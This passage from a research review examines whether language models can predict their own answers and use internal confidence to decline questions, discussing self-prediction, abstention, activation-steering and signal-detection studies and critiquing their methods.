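Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models directly about what they would say. The researchers asked for a property of the answer, because a model asked for the answer itself could succeed by simply answering the question. A typical prompt asked a model to suppose it had to complete a sentence about the summits of "Mount ___", and to give the second character of its reply. If the model would have written "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The model had to respond without writing out any reasoning.

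Before special training, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of question. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first, to see whether an outsider with the same record could do equally well:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
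|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) |

Although GPT-4o is the more capable model, it predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Its accuracy levelled off at about 35%, even with more examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, which means it internally computes what it would say and then identifies the relevant property of that output. This would explain why the trained models failed on longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since they could not compute a whole review before producing the first word.

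The comparison with a second model provides the outside observer that the Second Chance Game lacks, but it has a weakness. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) point out in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so one may predict itself better simply because the other is a poor match for it. GPT-4o may have been bad at imitating Llama, in which case Llama's advantage is little evidence of introspection. A model almost identical to the one it is predicting would be a fairer observer. Song and colleagues also question whether the ability can arise without training on self-prediction, since Binder's models needed that training to show it clearly.

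Ackerman believed that the Second Chance Game was the first evidence of self-modelling in language models that had not been trained for it. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues reported more evidence in *Me, Myself, and π* (March 2026). In one task, a model has to name a particular word, such as the sixth, of a reply it has not yet written. In another, it predicts which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Across the tasks, models predicted their own responses better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

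Song's objection applies to this result too, because the observers were again different models. More careful analysis could also explain why GPT-5.2's predictions in the dilemma task were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, which Naphade and colleagues take as evidence that it has access to its later decisions. In a smaller model, they found that asking for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, and they conjecture that this made its analysis more careful. A model that considers a dilemma more carefully may reach the same decision as one that reasons at length, without predicting anything about itself.

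### Octopuses and crows

In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports an informal test that comes close to the experiment suggested above, in which a model's current answer differs from the one it has to predict. He asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each in separate conversations. They chose the octopus 37 times out of 40.

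He then began 12 new conversations by asking the models for their second-favourite animal. They chose the octopus in 11 of them. When he next asked for their favourite, they mostly named crows or ravens. In the ten conversations where the octopus was second favourite and something else was first, he asked whether they would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for their favourite at the start. All answered no or probably not. They estimated that they would name the octopus between 0% and 30% of the time, while the true figure was between 70% and 100%, depending on the model.

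In *AI loves octopuses*, Sean Harrington had asked 22 models for their favourite animal 113 times each, and the octopus was the most common answer, at 37%. Someone who knew only this would have made a better guess than most of the models did about themselves, which is the reverse of privileged access.

A possible defence is that "you" refers only to the conversation so far, and that this conversation really does prefer crows. Schwitzgebel replies that an accurate model would then have explained that it would not have existed if he had asked a different question first. He also says he is interested only in whether models can report what they would have answered, not in whether they really have favourites.

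These models gave the answer that fitted the current conversation, without working out what they would have said in another one. If the models in the Second Chance Game did the same, they would still usually have avoided the right option, because nothing in the game had shifted their preferences. The comparison is only suggestive, since Schwitzgebel used newer models and few conversations, and his models had to stay consistent with what they had just written. Even so, it makes suppressing the current answer a more likely explanation of Ackerman's result than predicting the answer from an earlier conversation.

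### Is it like planning for breakfast?

Ackerman names the future-planning experiments on animals as one of his inspirations. He interprets them as tests of whether an animal can forecast its own behaviour and change what it does now. On that interpretation, a scrub-jay that hides food for the morning and a model that avoids its earlier answer both act on an expectation about themselves.

The resemblance doesn't go much further. Unlike the jay, the model responds immediately and has no later need to prepare for. The answer it has to anticipate also belongs to a conversation that is already over. A model that could represent only the present question could still play perfectly, so success in the game is not evidence of planning.

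The game is stricter than the tool experiments in one respect, because the model, unlike the apes, has no record of its past behaviour to predict from. But it may still rely on a public cue, since some wrong answers are tempting to almost everyone and a model could avoid those without knowing anything about itself. Researchers could check this by telling a model that another model's hidden answer was wrong. If GPT-4o avoided Grok 3's answers as well as it avoided its own, it would not need self-knowledge to pass.

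One of the tasks in *Me, Myself, and π* is closer to animal planning, because the model has to do something now that a copy of it will need later. The model sees a secret word and writes ten indirect clues, and a fresh copy then tries to guess the word from them. Naphade and colleagues found that every model's copies guessed more than 90% of the words, so the task hardly distinguished between models. The high scores also leave little room to show that a model writes better clues for itself than for others. In a harder version, a model could see several questions and save a hint for just one of them, and a copy would receive that hint when it took the test. The model should save the hint for a question that the copy would otherwise get wrong. If it chose better for its own copy than a very similar model did, it would have used knowledge of itself to prepare for a later need. Neither the jays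 nor the models in the Second Chance Game had to do this.

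## The abstention experiments: does confidence cause a model to decline?

In the Delegate Game, models passed more questions when their entropy was high, but an unmeasured feature of the questions could explain this correlation. To find out whether low confidence makes a model decline, a researcher has to change the confidence and see whether declining changes too. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, attempted this in an experiment with four phases:

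1. The model answers multiple-choice questions with no way to decline, and the researchers record its confidence.
2. It answers the same questions with declining as a fifth option.
3. The researchers push its internal activity towards high or low confidence while it chooses among the five options.
4. It answers again, with instructions to decline if its confidence is below a stated level.

The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The third phase, which required access to a model's internal activity, used only Gemma.

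### Confidence without an opt-out

The questions came from SimpleQA, the set of factual questions that Ackerman also used. Each had four options: the correct answer, a similar wrong answer, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one. The models had to answer with the digit of one option, without writing out any reasoning, so the probability of that digit served as a measure of confidence.

These raw probabilities were much too high. Kumaran and colleagues corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They used 1,000 separate questions to choose the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy. The constant for GPT-4o was 4.1. If GPT-4o gave one option 99% and split the rest equally among the others, the correction would lower its confidence to 57%.

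Measuring confidence before adding the opt-out was important because declining, once it is an option, shares the total probability with the four answers. A model that is about to decline must then have less probability left for the answers, so confidence measured at that stage would predict declining for a trivial reason.

### Free abstention

With no opt-out, GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right. When it could decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore 30.0 / 43.4, or 69.1%.

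The researchers then used logistic regression to predict which questions it would decline. This method fits an S-shaped curve:

chance of declining = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (confidence − T)))

T is the indifference point, the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer and decline, and b sets how steeply the curve falls as confidence rises. For GPT-4o, Kumaran and colleagues estimate T at about 77% and b at about 4.9, with confidence measured from 0 to 1. On this curve, GPT-4o declines 62% of the time when it is 67% confident, 38% when it is 87% confident, and 27% when it is 97% confident. The value of T is only approximate, because it comes to about 56% when calculated from the supplement's coefficients for a curve with confidence as the only predictor.

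Confidence predicted declining better than three public cues did, and its effect was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor. The cues were how often GPT-4o answered the question correctly over 20 runs with the options reordered, how closely text from Wikipedia matched the question, and ten measures of the question's wording and topic. The comparison with GPT-4o's average accuracy is the most informative because it suggests that declining depended on the model's state on a particular trial as well as on the question's usual difficulty. The other two controls are weaker because the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions and the ten measures captured only 23% of the variation in the questions' numerical representation.

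Confidence also did not explain most of the variation in whether the model declined. The curve based on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, on a scale from 0 (no better than knowing the overall rate of declining) to 1 (perfect prediction).

Response competition could produce the same result, because the model had low confidence in the first phase on the same questions where all four answers are weak. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that their measure comes from the same process that selects the answer, so this phase cannot show that the model evaluates its confidence separately.

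### How well the models used their confidence

GPT-4o gained 5.4 percentage points of accuracy by declining more than half of the questions. If its answers had stayed the same, it would have answered about 337 of the 566 declined questions correctly. This figure is rough because the model's original choice remained the most probable of the four answers on only 82% of questions.

A better strategy would have been to decline the 566 questions with the lowest confidence. The paper does not estimate how accurate GPT-4o would then have been, but its figures make an estimate possible. Suppose the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines how far apart the curves are:

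distance between the curves, in standard deviations = √2 × z(AUROC)

Here z converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. An AUROC of 0.90 gives a distance of 1.81. With the cutoff set so that 43.4% of all answers lie above it, about 94% of those answers would be correct, far above the 69.1% that GPT-4o achieved.

But that comparison is too harsh, because the 0.90 comes from the calibration questions. On the experimental questions, the supplement reports an AUROC of 0.746, which lowers the best accuracy to about 82%. The table shows the same calculation for all four models, using the AUROC from the experimental questions.

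| Model | Accuracy with no opt-out | Questions declined | Accuracy on questions answered | Estimated best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 86% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 78% |

The models achieved between about 30% and 50% of the improvement that their confidence made possible, though Gemma may have done better. The fourth column uses the paper's percentages of right and wrong answers, but the supplement also gives accuracies of 60.5% for Gemma and 73.1% for Qwen, which do not match those percentages. If 60.5% is correct, Gemma was close to the best result its confidence made possible. The other three models' decisions to decline reflected only part of the information they had about which answers were likely to be wrong, and the gap is too large for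 such details to change that conclusion.

### A false warning in the prompt

The prompt in the second phase warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry", but every question had a correct answer.

A model could therefore have chosen the fifth option because it rated all four answers as wrong. Suppose it has high confidence that a prize went to a particular person, but that person is the wrong answer and is not among the options. It would give none of the options a high probability and would decline. In the researchers' data, this would look the same as declining because of uncertainty.

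The instructions in the fourth phase contained no such warning, and confidence from the first phase still predicted declining. A follow-up study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), also compared the cautious wording with a neutral one. Models declined less often with the neutral wording, but they still declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The warning therefore probably made the models decline more often, and may have raised their indifference points, but it does not fully explain the relationship between confidence and declining.

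### Steering Gemma

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs. At each layer, the model represents what it has processed so far as a long list of numbers. The researcher adds another list, called a steering vector, to that list to push the activity in a chosen direction.

Kumaran and colleagues built their vector as follows:

1. They gave Gemma a separate set of questions with the opt-out available, and kept the trials on which it answered correctly.
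2. For each trial, they subtracted the probability of declining from the probability of the best answer. The result is the confidence margin.
3. They selected 25 trials with large margins and 25 with small ones, and balanced the two groups so that neither favoured a particular answer digit.
4. They subtracted the average internal activity in the small-margin group from the average in the large-margin group.

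Adding this vector should make Gemma more confident, and subtracting it should make Gemma less confident. The researchers tried both on 500 new questions. Without steering, Gemma declined about 28% of them. It declined 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

The paper does not report a test with a random vector, which would show whether any disturbance of the same size affects declining. But random disturbance is unlikely to explain the results, since steering in opposite directions had opposite effects and the effects grew steadily with the strength of the steering. So something in this direction of Gemma's internal activity controls how often it declines.

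To find out whether that something was confidence, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, exercise may lower blood pressure partly by reducing weight. They considered two possible steps: steering might shift probability from declining to the answers, which they called confidence redistribution, or it might change the decision rule, so that Gemma declined more or less often at the same confidence in its best answer.

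They attributed 67.1% of the effect to redistributed confidence and 26.2% to a changed rule. The effect left after accounting for both steps was −0.32, or 39% of the total effect of −0.82. The three percentages add up to more than 100% because effects in a logistic model do not add up exactly, as the paper notes.

### Is the steering result circular?

The paper does not raise the main objection to this analysis, which is that declining is already part of what the researchers call confidence. The two groups of trials behind the steering vector differed in both parts of the margin:

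| Trials | Confidence in the answer | Probability of declining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Small margin | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Of the 0.50 difference between the margins, 0.35 comes from confidence in the answer and 0.15 from the probability of declining. The vector may therefore partly encode "choose option 5". If so, adding or subtracting the vector could change how often Gemma declines even if its confidence in the answers played no part.

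The mediation analysis has a more serious problem. Gemma always gives the option with the highest probability, so it declines whenever declining is more probable than the best answer, which is when the margin is negative. The measure of redistributed confidence is the change in this same margin. The finding that steering affects declining by changing the margin is therefore true by definition, and it does not explain why the margin changed.

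Kumaran and colleagues explain that they used activity from trials with an opt-out because a steering vector should come from the setting in which it will be applied. This is a reasonable way to get an effective vector, but it does not answer the objection. In the supplement, they repeat the mediation analysis with controls for question difficulty, including one based on Gemma's own accuracy, and attribute 71.0% and 70.5% of the effect to redistributed confidence. But controlling for difficulty does not remove the probability of declining from the measure.

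Another analysis in the paper strengthens the objection. In the fourth phase, GPT-4o's confidence correlated with declining at −0.91 when measured with the opt-out present, and at −0.69 when measured in the first phase. The researchers concluded that confidence measured with the opt-out present is "post-decisional", meaning that it already reflects the decision to answer or decline. The activity used to compute the steering vector also came from trials with an opt-out, so it may be post-decisional too.

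Steering also mostly changed how often Gemma declined. As the share of questions it answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on them fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The response-strength model from the rat experiments would produce a similar pattern if the response of declining became weaker. The monkey experiments are more informative because disrupting the frontal cortex made the animals worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

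A vector built from the first phase would avoid much of this problem, because Gemma could not opt out then. The follow-up study used such a vector with a newer model.

### Telling a model how confident it must be

In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a given threshold, and otherwise to ask an all-knowing model for advice. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The model had to judge its confidence without writing it down.

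All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, so the instruction affected how often they declined. The researchers did not manipulate confidence in this phase, so the results again show only that it predicted declining fairly well. For GPT-4o, adding confidence from the first phase as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have an indifference point equal to its confidence. If it were 80% confident, it would answer at any threshold below 80% and decline at any threshold above it. GPT-4o instead followed this rule on average:

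threshold at the indifference point = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

By this calculation, when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it declined half the time even though the instruction required only 46% confidence. The corresponding figures were 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, which came closest to following the instruction.

GPT-4o's switch from answering to declining was also very gradual. According to the fitted curve, when it was 80% confident, it would decline about 18% of the time at a threshold of 0%, where it should always answer. At a threshold of 100%, where it should always decline, it would still answer about 15% of the time.

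GPT-4o's answers became more accurate as the threshold rose, but only by about 1.1 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the threshold. A well-calibrated model that followed the rule would get more than 90% of its answers right at a threshold of 90%. If GPT-4o started near its baseline accuracy of 64%, an improvement of about 10 points over the whole range would still leave it well below 90%.

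The models and prompts in the study were also partly selected for declining. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of questions in the second phase. This is understandable, since there was little to analyse, but it limits the paper's claim that using confidence in this way is a "convergent solution" across models, because a model that hardly used the opt-out did not count against the claim. Like the five rats that never declined in Foote and Crystal's experiment, Llama may have had usable confidence and not acted on it.

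Gemma needed a different prompt in the fourth phase because, with GPT-4o's prompt, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%. This choice exaggerates how readily Gemma follows a threshold, although 13 of the 20 paraphrases made it decline more than 80% of questions at that threshold. The choice is less of a problem for the link between confidence and declining, because the researchers did not choose the prompt for how well confidence predicted declining.

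*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes current models as often failing to abstain on factual questions. It tests whether models make fewer confident errors when they are told the rewards for answering and abstaining and given principles that encourage humility.

### Stated confidence and the decision to decline

So far, confidence has meant a number that researchers compute from token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its answer from the first phase and asked how likely that answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They call the model's rating verbal confidence.

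As in the studies that Steyvers and Peters review, verbal confidence predicted whether answers were right less well than calibrated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. But it still helped predict which questions each of the four models would decline after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence and the public cues. For GPT-4o in the second phase, adding verbal confidence raised the pseudo-R² from 0.153 to 0.215.

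Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models evaluate their answers in a separate process from the one that produces them, and that this evaluation also affects whether they decline to answer. But if that process were mainly estimating whether an answer is right, we would expect its estimates to be more accurate than they are.

The follow-up study examined this puzzle in eight model configurations, four of which reasoned in writing. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". This design prevents the opt-out from competing directly with the answer options. The models still declined more often after wrong answers than after correct ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points with the cautious wording.

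Kumaran compared how well each measure predicted the model's decision with how well it predicted correctness. Verbal confidence predicted the decision better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For calibrated confidence in the models without written reasoning, the difference was 0.015 and not statistically significant.

This gap could appear even if confidence is a genuine estimate of being right. If a model declines whenever its confidence falls below some level, confidence will predict declining better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran tested this explanation by removing the part of verbal confidence that calibrated confidence could account for. If verbal confidence were only a noisier estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. In the models without written reasoning, it still predicted declining (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about chance).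 The test assumes that calibrated confidence captures most of the model's information about whether it is right, so it is less conclusive for reasoning models, whose token probabilities are less informative.

### Steering without the opt-out

In the follow-up study, Kumaran recorded Gemma 4 31B's internal activity just after it had answered, before the prompt mentioned declining, and trained simple classifiers on that activity. They reached an AUROC of 0.94 when predicting whether Gemma would later decline, but only 0.66 when predicting whether its answer was right. Activity from the end of the question, before Gemma had seen the options, predicted whether it would decline with an AUROC of 0.68. The difficulty or topic of the question therefore explains part of the result, but most of the information about the decision appeared later.

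Kumaran also built two new steering vectors from this earlier activity, one by comparing answers that Gemma had rated with high and low verbal confidence, and the other by comparing answers with high and low calibrated confidence. The vectors overlapped, so he removed the shared part from each.

Steering towards low verbal confidence made Gemma decline more often. Steering towards high verbal confidence made it decline less often, but the effect was smaller, perhaps because Gemma declined only about 15% of questions to begin with. Steering with the vector based on calibrated confidence also changed how often it declined. Neither vector came from trials with an opt-out, so neither could have had the probability of opting out built into it. This is better evidence of causation than the original experiment, although it comes from one model and 200 test questions. In Gemma 3, the model in the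 original experiment, the two vectors were too similar to separate in this way.

The results support the claim that an internal state related to confidence affects whether a model declines. It is less clear what that state represents. Confidence usually means an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, but the direction in Gemma 4's activity that best predicted declining was almost unrelated to the one that best predicted correctness. Kumaran calls the state "commit-readiness", a readiness to stand by an answer, and suggests that post-training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious without making that caution depend on whether they are right.

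This could help explain why GPT-4o gained so little accuracy by declining more than half of its questions. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.746, compared with only 0.546 for its verbal confidence, and its decisions to decline followed both. To the extent that they followed verbal confidence, GPT-4o was declining answers for which it reported low confidence, many of which were correct.

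## What changes when the subject reads and writes text

Researchers ask of both animals and language models whether they decline the tests they would have failed, but the designs differ in most other respects:

| Feature | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Primary task | Classify a tone or a box of pixels, or remember a picture | Answer a written question |
| Source of the knowledge | The experimenter presents it, usually shortly before the test | Training text that the experimenter usually cannot search |
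| Learning the rules | Hundreds or thousands of rewarded trials | A paragraph of instructions |
| Payoffs | Food, tokens and timeouts | Points described in the prompt |
| Earlier rewards for declining | Mostly known to the laboratory | Post-training, whose details outsiders usually cannot see |
| The opt-out | A separate paddle, hole or symbol | Often a letter or phrase that competes with the answers |
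| Earliest choice | Before the test appears | After reading the question |
| Repeating a trial | The animal may remember it | The model has no memory of it |
| Internal activity | Researchers can record or disrupt parts of the brain | Researchers can read and alter all of it in open models, but not in closed ones |

### What researchers gain

A model remembers nothing between conversations, so a researcher can ask it a question in one conversation and ask whether it knows the answer in another. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* to keep a model's answer from influencing its claim to know. A person who has just answered a question may defend the answer simply because she gave it, and an experimenter can't make her forget it.

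Researchers can also easily run many trials with a language model. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, used 10,000 trials for most of their estimates and 20,000 for their easiest task. Each monkey in Brown and colleagues' comparison of prospective and concurrent choices completed 1,200 trials per condition. However, 10,000 trials with one model are data from one subject. Models from the same developer may also share training data and methods, so five of them may not count as five independent subjects.

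Researchers can alter an open model's internal activity and rerun the same questions, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma. This is much more precise than disrupting a region of a monkey's frontal cortex.

### Difficulty that anyone can read

A photograph of a flower gives a monkey little idea of whether it will remember the flower in thirty seconds. A question about a minor medieval treaty tells any reader that most people could not answer it. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three ways in which questions reveal whether a model will fail:

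- **Topic.** Llama 3 8B got nearly everything right in some domains of one question set and nearly everything wrong in others.
- **Format.** A guess is right half the time on a question with two options, and almost never on an open one.
- **Faulty questions.** If the answer key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" counts as wrong, although he worked in both.

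A model that declined whole topics would gain accuracy the same way the clock-watcher did by timing the delays. Seo and colleagues estimate how well information like a question's topic predicts errors by itself, and subtract that from the total. They conclude that existing methods for predicting a model's errors rely heavily on this kind of information. The subtraction assumes that the contributions of this information and self-knowledge add up, so the remainder is only an approximate measure of self-knowledge.

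A second model can also serve as the outside observer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with at least 70 billion parameters, to predict from a question alone whether it and the other model would answer correctly. The two were about equally good at predicting Qwen's success, and also at predicting Llama's. This suggests that neither had useful private information about itself.

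*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. Each pair of the three models studied agreed on about 80% of factual questions, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. An observer that detects only whether it knows the answer itself will therefore usually be right about the other model too, so its private information about itself can be mistaken for public information about the question.

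To get around this, Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from internal activity at the end of the question, before any answer. Some classifiers used the model's own activity and others used another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activity had no consistent advantage. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activity predicted its success better, by about 5%, in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions. It had no advantage on mathematics problems. The factual advantage grew through the model's layers, which would fit the model gradually retrieving a memory.

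This is the best control for public cues so far, but the 5% may overstate the private signal. On questions where the models disagree, anything the observer's activity reveals about its own success is misleading about the other model's. That can inflate the gap, though it could hardly create one if both models had only public information. The experiment also shows only that the private information exists. To find out whether a model uses it, researchers would have to check whether its opt-outs follow its own errors on these questions.

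People also rely on public cues. Park and colleagues note that people may report low confidence in a question because it looks difficult, regardless of what they know. An experiment that removes every public cue may therefore hold models to a standard that people would not meet. This is a fair objection to treating reliance on public cues as a failure, since a student who skips the organic chemistry questions because she usually gets them wrong is managing her work sensibly.

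A student can learn from her own mistakes that organic chemistry is hard for her. A model may have learned that the subject is hard from other people's complaints, and could decline the questions even if it would answer them well. Declining questions on a topic can therefore reflect either one's own past performance or a stereotype about how everyone performs. Testing people on the same questions, with the same statistical controls, would show how much private information they use beyond cues such as topic.

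### How many questions, and which ones

The number of questions a model declines depends partly on how willing it is to decline, and models differ greatly in this willingness. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, had 20 models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Five models kept nearly all their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, depending on the task, although nearly all of those that Cacioli scored were correct. Eight models withdrew wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at 39 points.

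A model that keeps everything may still have usable confidence, as Llama did in the abstention experiments. The groups are also tentative, because Cacioli tested each model only once, and moving the cutoffs by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

Some tests combine willingness, accuracy and discrimination in one score. In Li, Xu and colleagues' *AwarenessBench* (2026), a model earns credit for knowing its limits if it says it can solve a problem and gets it right, or says it can't and gets it wrong. A model that gets 90% of the problems right can therefore score 90% by always saying it can solve them. Li and colleagues also report that most models score below people on metacognition, but part of the metacognition score comes from a questionnaire in which models rate themselves. Another part rewards confidence that matches accuracy on average, which a model could achieve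 by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates willingness from discrimination. The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model claimed to know the answer. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it made the same claim. The measure of discrimination is

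d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z again gives the position on a standard normal curve. If a model simply becomes readier to claim knowledge, both rates rise and d′ stays the same. A d′ of 0 means that its claims are uninformative. Psychologists call this version type 2 d′, because it measures judgments about one's own answers, whereas type 1 d′ measures performance on the primary task.

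Park and colleagues tested three commercial models on trivia questions. The hit and false-alarm rates below follow from the percentages they report:

| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Claim matched result | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 85% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 91% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 82% | 0.95 |

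Gemini's claims matched its results most often, but mainly because it was usually right and nearly always claimed to know. It claimed to know 88% of the answers it got wrong. Claude's claims matched its results least often, because it denied knowing many answers that it could give. But it also denied knowing almost half of the answers it got wrong, so its d′ was the highest. GPT 5.2 had almost the same d′ as Claude, though it claimed to know answers much more readily.

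Type 2 d′ still depends on how hard the primary task is. Suppose a model must label sentences as positive or negative. If the evidence in a sentence is weak, it is a poor guide both to the right label and to whether the chosen label is right. Even an ideal observer, which bases its confidence on all the evidence it has, will then be bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the type 1 d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual type 1 d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 if the confidence ratings use all the available evidence. The next table compares two invented models with no preference for either label. It assumes the evidence for each label follows a normal curve of the same width.

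| | Type 1 d′ | Accuracy | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 69% | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 3 | 93% | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Model A is the better monitor because it uses all of its evidence, while Model B uses only two-thirds. Comparing AUROCs alone would favor Model B, which has the higher AUROC.

Servajean and Servajean asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium to judge the sentiment of sentences, tell spoken from written language, and detect whether a sentence was missing a "the". The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models used much of the available evidence but not all. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the sentiment task than Mistral had on the spoken-versus-written task, but a lower M-ratio.

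Meta-d′ requires a primary task with two options, which most question sets don't have. For open questions, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) instead calculates how much knowing a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For example, if a model gets half its answers right, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether each answer is right. If 90% of its more confident answers and 10% of the others are right, knowing its confidence lowers the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a 53% reduction. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the reduction on trivia questions ranged from 15% for Gemma 2 to 30% for Llama 3 before post-training.

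Keeping only the more confident half of the answers would raise Llama's accuracy from 48% to 74% and Gemma's from 63% to 80%. Gemma had less room to improve, but it also achieved a smaller share of the possible gain, 47% compared with Llama's 55%. The researcher discards the less confident answers in this calculation, so it measures how much the models' confidence could improve accuracy, not how well the models would decline questions themselves.

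Written answers are also harder to score than lever presses. Cacioli's first scoring program rejected many correct answers because they were part of longer sentences, which understated one model's accuracy by 13 points. Correcting the program moved that model from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. It also removed the paper's earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence.

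### Payoffs described in a sentence

Animals learn payoffs by experience. In *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, Englund and Beran describe a task in which rhesus monkeys earned a token for every box of pixels they classified correctly. They got food only by cashing in their tokens, and any error lost them all the tokens they had saved. When they had more tokens to lose, they cashed in instead of classifying for a wider range of difficult boxes.

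A language model only reads about the payoffs. It may ignore them, or it may become more cautious overall because people write cautiously about high stakes, without being especially cautious about the answers it is least sure of.

Servajean and Servajean tested the effect of such descriptions by telling models that one of the two labels carried a high risk if wrong. They measured the criterion, the point on the scale of evidence where a model switches from one label to the other. In all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion was more than 0.6 from neutral, making it less likely to use the risky label. For a model with a d′ of 2, a shift of 0.6 from neutral means it applies the risky label to 66% of the cases where that label is correct, down from 84%, and to 5% of the cases where it is wrong, down from 16%.

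If a model instead avoided the risky label at random, often enough to reduce correct uses to 66%, wrong uses would fall only to 12% and d′ would drop from 2 to about 1.6. Servajean and Servajean found no clear change in d′ in 23 of 27 comparisons, so the models seem to have avoided the risky label mainly when they had weak evidence for it. This makes d′ a useful control when researchers vary stated payoffs, although these models were choosing between labels and could not decline to answer.

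Stated payoffs can also mislead the researcher. In one task of his battery, Cacioli let models answer for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 71 of 72 questions directly. Cacioli contrasts this with how well they withdrew wrong answers afterwards, and suggests that judging an answer and choosing a strategy in advance are separate abilities.

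The payoffs are a simpler explanation. Even if a hint guaranteed the right answer, answering directly would be better for any model with more than a 50% chance of being right. Claude averaged 0.91 points per question and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.84, so both were right far more than half the time. Like the rats that never declined, they had little to gain from doing anything else. Gemma 1B failed more clearly, averaging 0.12 points when declining every question would have earned it 0.25.

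Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models departed from the confidence thresholds in their instructions because different models implicitly penalize errors and unnecessary abstentions differently. If so, the payoffs in a prompt may add to the penalties a model learned in training rather than replace them. A closer equivalent of the monkeys' task would let a model build up a score over a series of questions and lose it after an error. Researchers could then check whether the model declines more of the questions it is unsure about as its score grows.

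### When the opt-out competes with the answers

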